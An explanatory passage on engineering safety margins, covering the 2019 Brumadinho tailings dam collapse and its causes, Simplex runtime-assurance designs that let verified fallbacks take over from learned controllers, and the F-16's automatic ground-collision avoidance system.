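The dam held *tailings*, the wet, finely crushed waste left from processing ore. Its owners built it in ten raises between 1976 and 2013 by the *upstream method*, in which each new bank rests on tailings already deposited behind the previous one. The tailings therefore become part of the structure that holds them. The finished dam was 86 metres high, and the mine stopped adding tailings in July 2016.

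*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the collapse from the footage of two video cameras. At 12:28 on 25 January 2019 the crest dropped, and a fraction of a second later the lower face bulged outwards. The slope gave way in less than 10 seconds. Within five minutes 9.7 million cubic metres had flowed out, about three quarters of what the dam had held. Brazilian labour inspectors count 270 people dead or missing and estimate that the mud moved at about 80 kilometres per hour (Ministério da Economia, *Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho*, 2019). At that speed it would have reached the mine's offices and canteen, about a kilometre downstream, in about 45 seconds.

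### What the instruments recorded

Robertson and colleagues were a panel of four engineers whom the dam's owner, Vale, had commissioned through its lawyers. They reviewed the records of every monitoring system on the dam:

| Instrument | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey markers | 14 along the crest, read about once a month | No clear trend |
| Inclinometers (tubes that register sideways movement inside the dam) | Six in use, only two of them with more than one reading | No significant movement |
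| Ground-based radar | A scan every three minutes from March 2018 | No significant movement before the collapse |
| Piezometers (pipes that measure water pressure) | More than 100 installed since 1996, some read every five minutes in the last two weeks | Water level steady or slowly falling |

Drone video of the dam from a week before the collapse shows no signs of distress. After the collapse, the panel also analysed satellite radar images, which are roughly ten times as precise as the ground-based radar. The images showed that the face of the dam had been moving by less than 36 millimetres a year, mostly downwards, which is consistent with ordinary settlement. That is about 0.1 millimetres a day, whereas the lowest velocity trigger in the published Bingham Canyon plans is 1.3 millimetres a day.

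A more sensitive trigger would not have helped much. The manufacturer quoted a precision of 3 millimetres a month for the ground radar, about the same as the real movement, and damp vegetation produced false readings of up to 700 millimetres a month. A threshold low enough to catch the real movement would have caused constant false alarms.

The earliest immediate sign the panel found was a faint ground vibration on a nearby seismograph, 28 seconds before the crest visibly moved. Even this would have made a poor alarm, because the seismograph had recorded vibrations of similar size in June 2018, on the day of a drilling incident that the dam survived.

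The dam was extensively monitored, but some of the monitoring was faulty. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) describes an audit that the inspection company TÜV SÜD delivered to Vale in August 2018. Some piezometer records put the water above ground level, many records were missing, and every inclinometer had an installation fault.

Petley (2020), in *Brumadinho*, accepts the panel's finding that nobody could have anticipated the failure through monitoring. A reader who works in slope monitoring objected in a comment on the post that freely available satellite data had contained precursors for years. Better instruments could have measured the 36 millimetres, but somebody would still have had to distinguish them from the settlement of a dam that would not fail.

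### Static liquefaction

Loosely settled grains pack more tightly when sheared. If water fills the gaps between them, it has to drain out first. The grains keep carrying the load if the shearing is slow enough for the water to drain. Otherwise, the trapped water takes on part of the load, so the grains press on each other less and lose friction. Engineers call this *static liquefaction* when no earthquake or other shaking causes it.

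The Mohr-Coulomb rule from the sliding slab covers this if the water pressure comes off the normal stress:

shear strength = (normal stress − water pressure) × tan(friction angle)

Suppose the normal stress at one point in the dam is 400 kPa, the water pressure is 150 kPa, and the friction angle is 34 degrees, a typical value for iron ore tailings. The strength is then 169 kPa. If the grains collapse into a tighter packing and the water pressure jumps to 350 kPa, the strength falls to 34 kPa, a fifth of what it was, although the weight on that point hasn't changed.

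*Drained strength* is the resistance of tailings that deform slowly enough for water to escape, and *undrained strength* is their resistance when the water can't escape. Engineers often estimate undrained strength as a fraction of the vertical stress that the grains carry. Safety calculations made before the dam failed used a fraction of 0.26. If the stress in the example is vertical, the grains carry 250 kPa and the undrained strength is 65 kPa, well under half the drained value.

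### One dam, four factors of safety

Which strength an engineer chooses largely determines whether the dam looks safe. Wates (2024), in *Application of bursting pressure and conventional drained behavioural theory*, calculated drained factors for the full slope, which can stand beside the undrained ones from the audit and the panel:

| Calculation | Strength assumed | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
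| Wates, with measured water levels | Drained | 2.4 |
| Wates, with the panel's higher water level | Drained | 1.6 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Undrained, peak strength from new laboratory tests | About 1.5 |
| TÜV SÜD's 2018 audit | Undrained, average strength | 1.09 |

A comparison by the consulting firm Norwest gives 1.5 as the minimum long-term factor of safety in Brazilian, Canadian and Australian guidance. Both drained results meet this minimum, but the audit's undrained result is far below it.

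TÜV SÜD nevertheless concluded that the dam was stable against liquefaction, on the grounds that a factor above 1.05 covered possible error in the calculation method. Emerman objects, with good reason, that the real error lies in incomplete knowledge of the tailings. A 5% allowance for error in the calculation covers only a small part of one of the five sources of failure that Hansson lists. The auditors had also used average strengths, and water pressures that they considered unreliable. In the lognormal model, a median factor of 1.09 gives a 19% probability of failure even if the standard deviation of its logarithm is only 0.1.

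Liquefaction was a recognised possibility at this dam. Emerman (2019) also summarises a thesis in which a Vale engineer, Washington Pirete, used the company's data to assess the dam's stability against liquefaction as of 2010.

The panel's factor of about 1.5 is harder to explain, because it assumes undrained conditions and still looks acceptable. Robertson and colleagues point out that if the dam's factor had been close to 1, the dam should have cracked and bulged, because soil has to deform before it reaches its peak strength. They found that iron oxide had bonded the grains together. The bonds made the tailings stronger than earlier calculations assumed, but also brittle, so the tailings lost most of their strength after little further deformation.

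The standard calculation averages the factor of safety along the whole sliding surface and assumes that every part can hold its peak strength while the others reach theirs. Suppose the surface consists of ten equal pieces in a row, each with a load of 100, a peak strength of 150 and a strength of 30 once it has failed, so the average factor is 1.5. If two neighbouring pieces in the middle fail, the average is still 1.26, but those two can carry only 60 of their combined load of 200 and pass on the other 140. If the pieces on either side take half each, their loads rise to 170, so they fail too, and the failure spreads along the row as it can among coal pillars.

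A margin therefore has to be calculated for the way the structure will actually fail. The drained factor of 1.6 may well have been correct for a slow slide, which is not how the dam failed. The cart's handover rule could have the same defect. Its 11.4 metres protect against hitting the wall, but if the cart is carrying a tall load, full braking may tip it over, and starting to brake earlier does not reduce that risk.

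### Creep under a constant load

*Creep* is slow deformation under constant load. Loose samples of the tailings crept in the panel's laboratory tests, and brittle material can tolerate very little creep. One sample loaded with dead weights failed after shortening by only 0.7%, so abruptly that the laboratory couldn't measure its remaining strength.

Creep can use up a margin while every input to the usual calculation stays the same or improves. Nobody had raised the dam since 2013 or added tailings since July 2016, and the average water level had dropped by about 1.4 metres in the upper part and 0.5 metres in the lower part. An engineer who repeated the standard calculation each year with the same strengths would have found a steady or slightly rising factor of safety. Coal pillars also weaken over decades, but miners can see the coal flaking off.

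Robertson and colleagues attribute the collapse to creep combined with rain. Damp tailings above the water level get some of their strength from suction, the pull of the water between the grains, and the heavy rains of late 2018 reduced that strength by up to 15 kPa. In their simulations, the loss of suction could not bring the dam down by itself. Creep alone could, but the simulated movements matched the real ones poorly. Combining the two reproduced the dam's small movements in its last year and the shape of the collapse.

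A modelling study published in 2024 simulated the dam's whole life and found that creep alone was enough to cause the collapse. Slip surfaces formed in layers of fine tailings while the dam was growing. After the mine stopped adding tailings, creep kept extending them until two had merged to a length of about 250 metres, and the slope's movement then accelerated uncontrollably. The surface moved only about 30 millimetres in the final year. The simulated dam collapsed about when the real one did, but creep rates from another laboratory test on the same tailings produced a collapse in January 2017 instead, so the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Both accounts found that creep could cause a collapse, and they disagree mainly about how much the rain contributed.

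Other engineers blame drilling. According to Wates, the prosecutors' experts concluded that fluid from a borehole being drilled when the dam collapsed had raised the water pressure enough to trigger the failure. The panel simulated that borehole and ruled it out as the cause. Wates finds neither explanation persuasive and suspects an incident in June 2018, when a crew drilling a drain near the foot of the dam lost control of the hole and muddy water came out of the slope. Wates calculates that the lower part of the slope had a drained factor of safety of only about 1 if the water stood as high as the panel assumed, so extra water pressure could have made it give way and stop supporting the rest. A weakness of this account is that the dam stood for another seven months and the crest showed no visible distress.

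The drain was meant to make the dam safer by lowering the water level, and Vale installed no more drains after the incident. Even if Wates is wrong about the cause, engineers can't assume that a protective measure is harmless to a brittle structure. A fallback controller could also do harm, because its first action may be sudden.

### Designing without knowing the trigger

The proposed triggers are rain, drilling and the passage of time, and a mine can't prevent all three. Yet the 2018 audit relied partly on preventing triggers. Insurance Journal's *Audit of Burst Brazil Tailings Dam Raised Concerns over Drainage, Monitoring* (2019) quotes the audit's advice to reduce the possibility of a trigger, for instance by avoiding vibrations.

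The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), which followed the disaster, requires mine operators to address brittle failure modes with conservative design criteria, "independent of trigger mechanisms". For these modes, operators must rely on the conservative design rather than on the *observational method*, in which engineers monitor a structure and carry out prepared measures if it behaves worse than expected. They must use that method fully for failure modes that are not brittle. The two requirements set no minimum factor of safety, so their effect depends on what each designer considers conservative.

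One way to meet such a requirement is to assume that liquefaction has already happened and calculate the factor with the strength that remains. In the row of ten pieces, this gives 0.3 instead of 1.5, so the slope is unacceptable whatever the trigger might be. Engineers already did something similar for earthquakes. The guidance that Norwest compares sets a minimum post-earthquake factor of 1.2 in Canada and between 1.0 and 1.2 in Australia. These are lower than the usual 1.5, but a designer has to meet them assuming much weaker material.

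The cart's rule was also independent of triggers, since it assumed maximum acceleration whatever the cause. A rule based on observation, such as handing over when the controller's steering errors grow, would catch a controller that gets gradually worse but not one that drives perfectly until it meets an unfamiliar input and then heads for the wall. Before relying on such a rule, a designer needs evidence that the controller's failures develop slowly enough to measure.

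Wates thinks the industry has drawn too much from one dam failure. Engineers now concentrate on undrained strength and the strength left after liquefaction, and some no longer trust observation to give warning. But many tailings dams in southern Africa have stood for decades with low undrained factors of safety, a good proportion of them below 1. This is a fair point about how often such dams fail, and it resembles van der Merwe and Mathey's argument that standing pillars have to be counted too. An undrained factor below 1 evidently does not mean that collapse is imminent. However, the survival of these dams is less reassuring about any particular dam, because Feijão Dam I was also standing, with no visible distress, a week before it failed.

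Existing dams are the hardest case, since engineers can't easily replace the material inside them. Brazil's government has committed to decommissioning all upstream mining dams, but this can involve drilling into or digging out the same brittle tailings. Where an upgrade is not viable, the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* requires operators to reduce both the probability of a failure and its consequences as far as reasonably practicable. Operators can reduce the consequences without knowing how strong the tailings are or what might trigger a collapse. At Feijão, moving the offices and canteen out of the valley would have saved many of the people who died.

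## The Simplex architecture: switching while the fallback can still recover

Nobody could predict what would trigger the collapse at Brumadinho, so the dam needed a design that would hold whatever the trigger. Similarly, control engineers can't list every way a new, complicated software controller might fail, so they try to build systems that stay safe however it fails.

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it so that operators could change control software without stopping the system (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simpler, verified fallback, and a *decision module*. In each control period, the interval between commands, the decision module sends the machine either the advanced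 controller's command or the fallback's.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A user can rely on a fast program that nobody can prove correct by checking that each output is in order, and running a slow, proven program if the output is wrong or late. Controllers are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's decision module instead checks whether the fallback can still handle the state that the command leads to. It rejects the command if it might lead to instability, and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, generalises this to combining any two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

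Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can stabilise. Part of the reason to trust the secondary controller is its record, as with Salamon's standing pillars.

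According to Sha, engineers who use this design must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have assumed. The approach is still current. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

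### Computing the recoverable set

The cart's recoverable set took one line of arithmetic, but for most machines engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction is a rough example. A machine that starts in the region where the function is below some value c stays in that region under the fallback, because the function keeps falling. If the whole region lies within the operating limits, and the fallback never needs more force there than it can apply, every state in the region is recoverable.

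Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, use several simulated machines, one of which is small enough to work through by hand. A motor balances a rod upright; the rod is one metre long and weighs one kilogram. The learned controller chooses a torque and how long to hold it. The fallback is a *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of error and effort. With angles in radians, it applies

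torque = −(10.92 × angle + 2.88 × angular speed)

up to the motor's limit of 2 newton-metres. Solving the regulator's design equation also gives a Lyapunov function:

V = 17.0 × angle² + 7.28 × angle × angular speed + 0.96 × angular speed²

The largest such region in which the fallback never needs more than 2 newton-metres is V ≤ 0.46, which is an ellipse on a plot of angle against speed.

A rod at rest is inside the ellipse up to an angle of 9.5 degrees, but velocity matters just as much as angle. At 8.6 degrees, V is 0.38 for a rod at rest, 0.08 for one swinging back upright at half a radian per second, and 1.17, far outside the ellipse, for one falling away at that speed. If the rod is falling away faster than about 1 radian per second, even full torque can't bring it back upright. A threshold on the current angle alone would treat all these cases the same. Bingham Canyon's engineers watch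 velocity as well as displacement for the same reason.

The ellipse is conservative. Gravity overcomes the motor's full torque only beyond 23.6 degrees, so for a rod at rest the true edge of the recoverable set lies between 9.5 and 23.6 degrees. Engineers can narrow this gap with *reachability analysis*, which computes all the states a machine could reach from a given set of starting states, but it requires much more computation.

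Haroon and colleagues use a simpler handover rule. The fallback takes over when the angle predicted for the next update exceeds a threshold, which they set below the angle at which the fallback *saturates*, meaning that it already needs the actuator's full strength. They did this for four machines:

| Machine | Threshold | Fallback saturates at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod on a motor | 8.6° | 10.5° | 1.22 |
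| Pole on a cart | 12.0° | 29.9° | 2.49 |
| Quadrotor drone, two dimensions | 9.6° | 12.0° | 1.25 |
| Quadrotor drone, three dimensions | 10.1° | 12.6° | 1.25 |

The ratio resembles a factor of safety, but it counts only the part of the fallback's effort that responds to the angle. A rod at 8.6 degrees that is falling at half a radian per second requires 3.1 newton-metres from the fallback, about 1.5 times what the motor can deliver. The pole on the cart has the highest ratio, with a margin of 2.49 on saturation, but its threshold is also the angle at which the experiment counts as a failure. Its margin on that operating limit is therefore only 1.0, and its protection comes from predicting the angle one update ahead.

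### Why the switch must come before the edge

As with the cart, the switch has to come before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to switch one control period early. Engineers can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the machine could move in one period. They can simulate the proposed command for one period and switch if the machine ends up outside the set. If the outcome is uncertain, they can compute every state the machine might reach in that period and switch if any lies outside the set.

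All three depend on how well the engineers know the machine. Suppose a haul truck in an open pit drives towards the edge of a dump under a learned speed controller, and the fallback applies the brakes. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the truck by 5 metres per second squared. If the truck keeps a constant speed v during the delay, it needs

stopping distance = 0.3 × v + v² / (2 × 5)

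or 13 metres from 10 metres per second. On a wet road, the brakes might manage only 3 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.0 m | 5.7 m | 1.42 |
| 10 m/s | 13.0 m | 19.7 m | 1.51 |
| 20 m/s | 46.0 m | 72.7 m | 1.58 |

The last column gives the smallest factor on the dry stopping distance that would cover the wet stopping distance. It rises with speed because water lengthens only the braking part of the distance, and braking makes up more of the total at higher speeds. At very high speeds the factor would approach 5/3, or about 1.67.

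A fixed factor of 1.5 therefore gives less protection when the truck has more energy. From 5 metres per second, the truck stops 30 centimetres short of the limit. From 10 metres per second, it reaches the limit at walking pace, and from 20 metres per second, it reaches the limit at 17 kilometres per hour.

The margin would be better placed on the braking rate, since that is the uncertain quantity. If the engineers assume 3 metres per second squared throughout, the formula gives the right distance at every speed, but on a dry road at 20 metres per second the truck brakes 27 metres earlier than it needs to. The margin also covers only the road conditions the engineers imagined, so it would still be too small on wet clay that allowed 2 metres per second squared.

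On a 10% downhill ramp, gravity reduces the truck's braking rate by about 1 metre per second squared. The truck can get the gradient from a map, so the calculation should include this effect and leave the margin to cover unknown effects.

*RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that physical failures can change how a system behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. The proof that the fallback works assumes that the machine behaves as its designers modelled it.

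### Deriving the switching condition from a barrier

A *barrier certificate* is another way to prove that a fallback is safe. It is a function of the machine's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that cannot cross from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. For the haul truck on a dry road, one such function is

h = distance to the limit − v² / (2 × 5)

Here h is the distance that would be left between the truck and the limit after the truck braked to a stop. Under full braking, the distance to the limit and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. If the truck continues at 10 metres per second, h falls by 10 metres every second, or by 3 metres during the 0.3-second delay. The switch must therefore come while h is at least 3 metres, which again puts the truck at least 13 metres from the limit.

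Damare, Roy and colleagues automate this for more complicated systems in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. Their method predicts h one control period ahead from its current value and rates of change, subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction, and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state is so close to the edge of its allowed range that the error bound might not hold. These checks take little computation because the decision module only evaluates a polynomial.

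They tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage was supposed to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts, so the upper limit was 0.4944. To see how early the rule would trigger a switch, they installed a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch came at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, about three 3.2-millisecond control periods before the voltage would have crossed the limit. By then, the voltage had risen about 84% of the way from 0.48 kilovolts to the limit.

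As Damare and colleagues note, this suggests that the rule is not too conservative. But a margin of nine milliseconds is adequate only if the model is good, and the method did not yet account for noise or other uncertainty in how the network behaves. The researchers also searched 100,000 starting states for inputs that would fool a trained neural controller, and found five. All five led to a violation when the neural controller ran alone, but none did with the Simplex design.

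### An unverified fallback

Both methods require somebody to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking plans while the machine runs. In every period, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's command and continues with the fallback's own. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays within its operating limits throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. If the module accepts the sequence, it sends the first command and stores the rest.

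If the next proposal fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan. By induction, the machine always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. Neither controller has to be right for this to hold, but if both are bad, the machine will spend much of its time following stored plans.

The check needs an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues argue that this is not a great burden, because conventional design needs one too. In their largest test, 15 simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The closest any two came was 1,500.5 feet.

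Clearing the 1,500-foot separation limit by only six inches would be alarming with real aircraft. The decision module could allow it because it predicted the aircraft's motion with the same model that simulated them. Any useful margin has to come from the limit itself, which is three times the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. The rule reduced unnecessary intervention. With four aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the new design let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes. With three aircraft, the existing system let two of them come within 175 feet of each other.

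### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command entirely. A *safety filter* changes it only as much as necessary. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly h may fall. For the truck, the filter might let h shrink by at most half its current value per second. Ignoring the delay, the highest acceleration it permits is then

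5 × (0.5 × h / v − 1)

At 10 metres per second and 40 metres from the limit, h is 30 metres and the truck may accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At the same speed but 30 metres from the limit, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 20 metres from the limit it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. If the learned controller is already braking hard enough, the filter does not change its command.

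A filter is gentler than a switch, but it intervenes sooner. With the settings above, the filter prevents the truck from accelerating once it is within 30 metres, whereas the Simplex rule would not intervene until 13 metres. A constant larger than 0.5 would make the filter intervene later and brake more abruptly. Both rules fail in the same way on a wet road because they assume that the brakes can deliver 5 metres per second squared.

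Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prefer switching for three reasons. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn a filter's constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its actuators. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and for some machines nobody can guarantee that the solver will finish in time. When several constraints conflict, there may be no permitted command.

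Another alternative is *blending*, which takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and shifts the weight towards the fallback as the danger increases. The transition is smooth, but an average of two safe commands is not always safe. If the learned controller steers left around a boulder and the fallback steers right, equal weights send the truck straight into it.

### Returning control

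In the original Simplex design, once the advanced controller proposed an unrecoverable command, it stayed off until somebody turned it back on. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control automatically. One version simulates the learned controller for some time ahead and returns control if no new handover would occur. The other returns control once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

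They use the second version for a simulated rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance combines 0.20 metres for braking, a required clearance of 0.20 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.40 metres is the distance the rover covers in five control periods at full speed, so control can't pass back and forth in every period.

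Phan and colleagues say that the return rule doesn't affect safety, because the handover rule applies again as soon as the learned controller regains control. The same reasoning lets miners return below a slope at Bingham Canyon while the radars keep running. This reasoning holds as long as the handover rule is right. If the fallback took over because of something the rule doesn't measure, such as a wet road reported by radio, the return rule could put the learned controller back in control of the truck while the road was still wet.

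While the fallback is driving, Phan and colleagues also retrain the network, penalising it for proposing commands that would have triggered a handover. After about 71,000 updates, handovers occurred in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and the rover reached its target in 970, up from 865. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less. The training and test runs used the same 12 obstacles in the same places, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. A network that learns from the check may also learn to propose unsafe commands that pass it.

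The penalty was essential. In a separate experiment with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's and having the networks learn from the replacement. These networks still proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received a penalty instead never did.

However, a penalty cannot replace the handover. Haroon and colleagues trained a controller for their two-dimensional quadrotor with a penalty but no override, and even at its best it was beyond the safety threshold 35% of the time. They list zero violations "by construction" for the version with the override, but they prove only that the Lyapunov function does not rise while the fallback acts. The angle can still grow briefly while the function falls.

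### Recoverable sets for the road ahead

A recoverable set that holds in all conditions must be small, because it contains only the states that are recoverable in the worst conditions. Jäger and colleagues reduce this limitation by computing separate sets for different conditions and combining them while the machine runs.

Their machine is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The fallback steers towards a point further along the path, and whether it can recover depends on how sharply the path bends and in which direction. The engineers divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and use reachability analysis to find the recoverable states for each. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and treats a state as recoverable only if it is recoverable for every range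 the robot might meet before recovery is complete. The switching decision takes 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

This is a more elaborate version of the haul truck's map of gradients, and it relies on the map in the same way. The robot estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. With many points, it can underestimate a sharp bend and switch too late, but with few, noise causes false alarms.

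The most useful result is about how far ahead the decision module has to look. In theory, one control period is enough. Jäger and colleagues tested this by making the robot steer the wrong way, first in a simulation with the same equations as the design, then in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally on the real robot. The largest distances from the path were:

| Test | Looking 0.05 s ahead | 0.5 s ahead | 0.75 s ahead |
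|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the design equations | 0.98 m | – | – |
| Realistic simulation, circular path | 3.28 m | 0.81 m | 0.47 m |
| Real robot, circular paths | 11.44 m | 1.11 m | 0.68 m |

In runs that used the design equations, a margin of one period kept the robot within its limit all 4,000 times. In the realistic simulation, ten periods seemed to be enough. On the real robot, ten were not quite enough, and only fifteen worked in every configuration. The margin had to grow as the tests became more realistic, and nobody could have calculated it from the proof, because it compensates for what the proof leaves out.

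Even fifteen periods is provisional. At that setting, the real robot's fallback took control 70 times without a violation, but a failure rate of around 4% could still produce that result. Jäger and colleagues then used twelve periods when they let a neural network drive an urban route. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and needed about one short intervention per run.

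The violations at ten periods occurred in a version with two fallbacks, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one, when control passed directly to the faster one. In simulation, combining the two had let the learned controller stray further before a handover, so adding a fallback improved performance but also introduced a new way to fail.

### Gain and phase margins

Control theory has safety margins that are older than Simplex and apply to the fallback itself. A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it. If it acts too strongly or too late, it overshoots, and each correction can be larger than the last. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the response could be strengthened before the corrections start to grow. The *phase margin* is how much the response could be delayed before they grow, in degrees of one cycle of the oscillation. If a cycle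 takes 3 seconds, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows an extra delay of half a second.

The gain margin is close to a factor of safety, since it is the strength at which the loop becomes unstable divided by its actual strength. Engineers commonly ask for a margin of about 2, which may be too little for a haul truck. A loaded truck can weigh more than twice as much as an empty one, so the same brake force slows the empty truck more than twice as quickly. A speed controller tuned for the loaded truck would need a gain margin above 2 just to stay stable through an ordinary day of loading and unloading.

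Linear-quadratic regulators, such as Haroon and colleagues' fallbacks, have excellent stability margins in theory. If the regulator measures the full state exactly and acts continuously, the loop remains stable even if the regulator's response falls by half or grows without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Consistent with this, the simulated pole on a cart stayed up when it was 30% lighter than the design assumed, which makes it respond 43% more strongly to the same force. However, the fallback had to take over in 14% of control steps, compared with less than 0.1% normally.

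Sensors on real machines rarely measure everything a regulator needs, so engineers usually add an estimator that reconstructs the missing quantities from noisy readings. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (John Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins, even when the regulator, the estimator and the combination are all optimal.

Doyle proved it with an example that has only two state variables. Its upper gain margin is

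1 + 1 / (f × d)

where f describes how aggressively the regulator responds and d how aggressively the estimator does. Both depend on the designer's weights. If f and d are both 10, the margin is 1.01, so an actuator slightly more than 1% stronger than the model makes the system unstable. Larger weights bring the margin as close to 1 as anyone likes. Many controllers of this type have good margins, but the designer has to check, because optimal performance on the model doesn't imply any tolerance for errors in it.

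The regulator's own guarantee is also easy to lose, because it assumes that the regulator acts continuously. The fallback for Haroon and colleagues' three-dimensional quadrotor holds each command for 0.04 seconds. In the linearised model, this makes some errors grow by 19% with every update, and the fallback would be stable only with intervals below about 0.037 seconds. The ratio of 1.25 for this quadrotor is therefore a margin on a fallback that does not stabilise it.

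Haroon and colleagues deliberately left the flaw in to see how the learned controller would perform where the proof no longer applied. The controller never triggered the fallback, even with the drone's mass 30% too high or too low and with gusts of extra thrust. This is good evidence about the learned controller in those conditions, but the tests didn't show what would have happened after a handover, because none took place.

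## Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 and learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has years of evidence about what happens after a handover, although its fallback takes over from human pilots rather than learned controllers. In autumn 2014 the Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground.

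*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one such takeover from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot could not respond to cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

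Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. In Simplex terms, the human pilot is the capable controller that nobody can verify, and the software is the simple fallback.

### Predicting the recovery path

Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, a computer on board can calculate where it would take the aircraft. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a flight-test briefing, outlines the calculation:

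1. The computer predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. This includes the delay before the manoeuvre starts, the roll, the pull and the climb afterwards, and it depends on the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
2. It collects ground heights from a stored map around the projected course, groups them by distance, and keeps the highest in each group.
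3. It compares the path with this terrain profile plus a buffer, and starts the recovery if the two would touch.

Keeping only the highest point is cautious because it treats a peak off to one side as if it were straight ahead. A wider scan would cover more of the paths the aircraft might take but would also cause more unnecessary recoveries.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 metres per second and begins a 5 g pull-up after a one-second delay. Gravity cancels about 1 g, leaving about 4 g to bend the path into a circle with a radius of 250² / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres. During the pull-up, the aircraft loses 1,590 × (1 − cos(dive angle)) metres of height.

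| Dive angle | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull | Total | Lost in a further 1.5 s of diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 43 m | 24 m | 68 m | 65 m |
| 30° | 125 m | 213 m | 338 m | 188 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 796 m | 1,013 m | 325 m |

A fixed buffer of 188 metres would start the recovery 1.5 seconds early in the 30-degree dive, 4.3 seconds early in the shallow dive and only 0.9 seconds early in the steep one. Skoog's briefing therefore recommends measuring test margins in time, which already accounts for speed and dive angle. The haul truck had a similar problem when its margin was on the stopping distance instead of the braking rate.

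### Why preventing collisions comes last

The developers ranked their requirements for Auto GCAS:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it seems backwards for collision avoidance. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.

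When data is missing, Bingham Canyon's engineers do the opposite and clear the area. Both rules are sensible, because miners can leave a road safely without knowing what the slope is doing, while a 5 g pull in an unknown direction can kill the pilot. The aircraft also still has a pilot, who is probably flying it properly.

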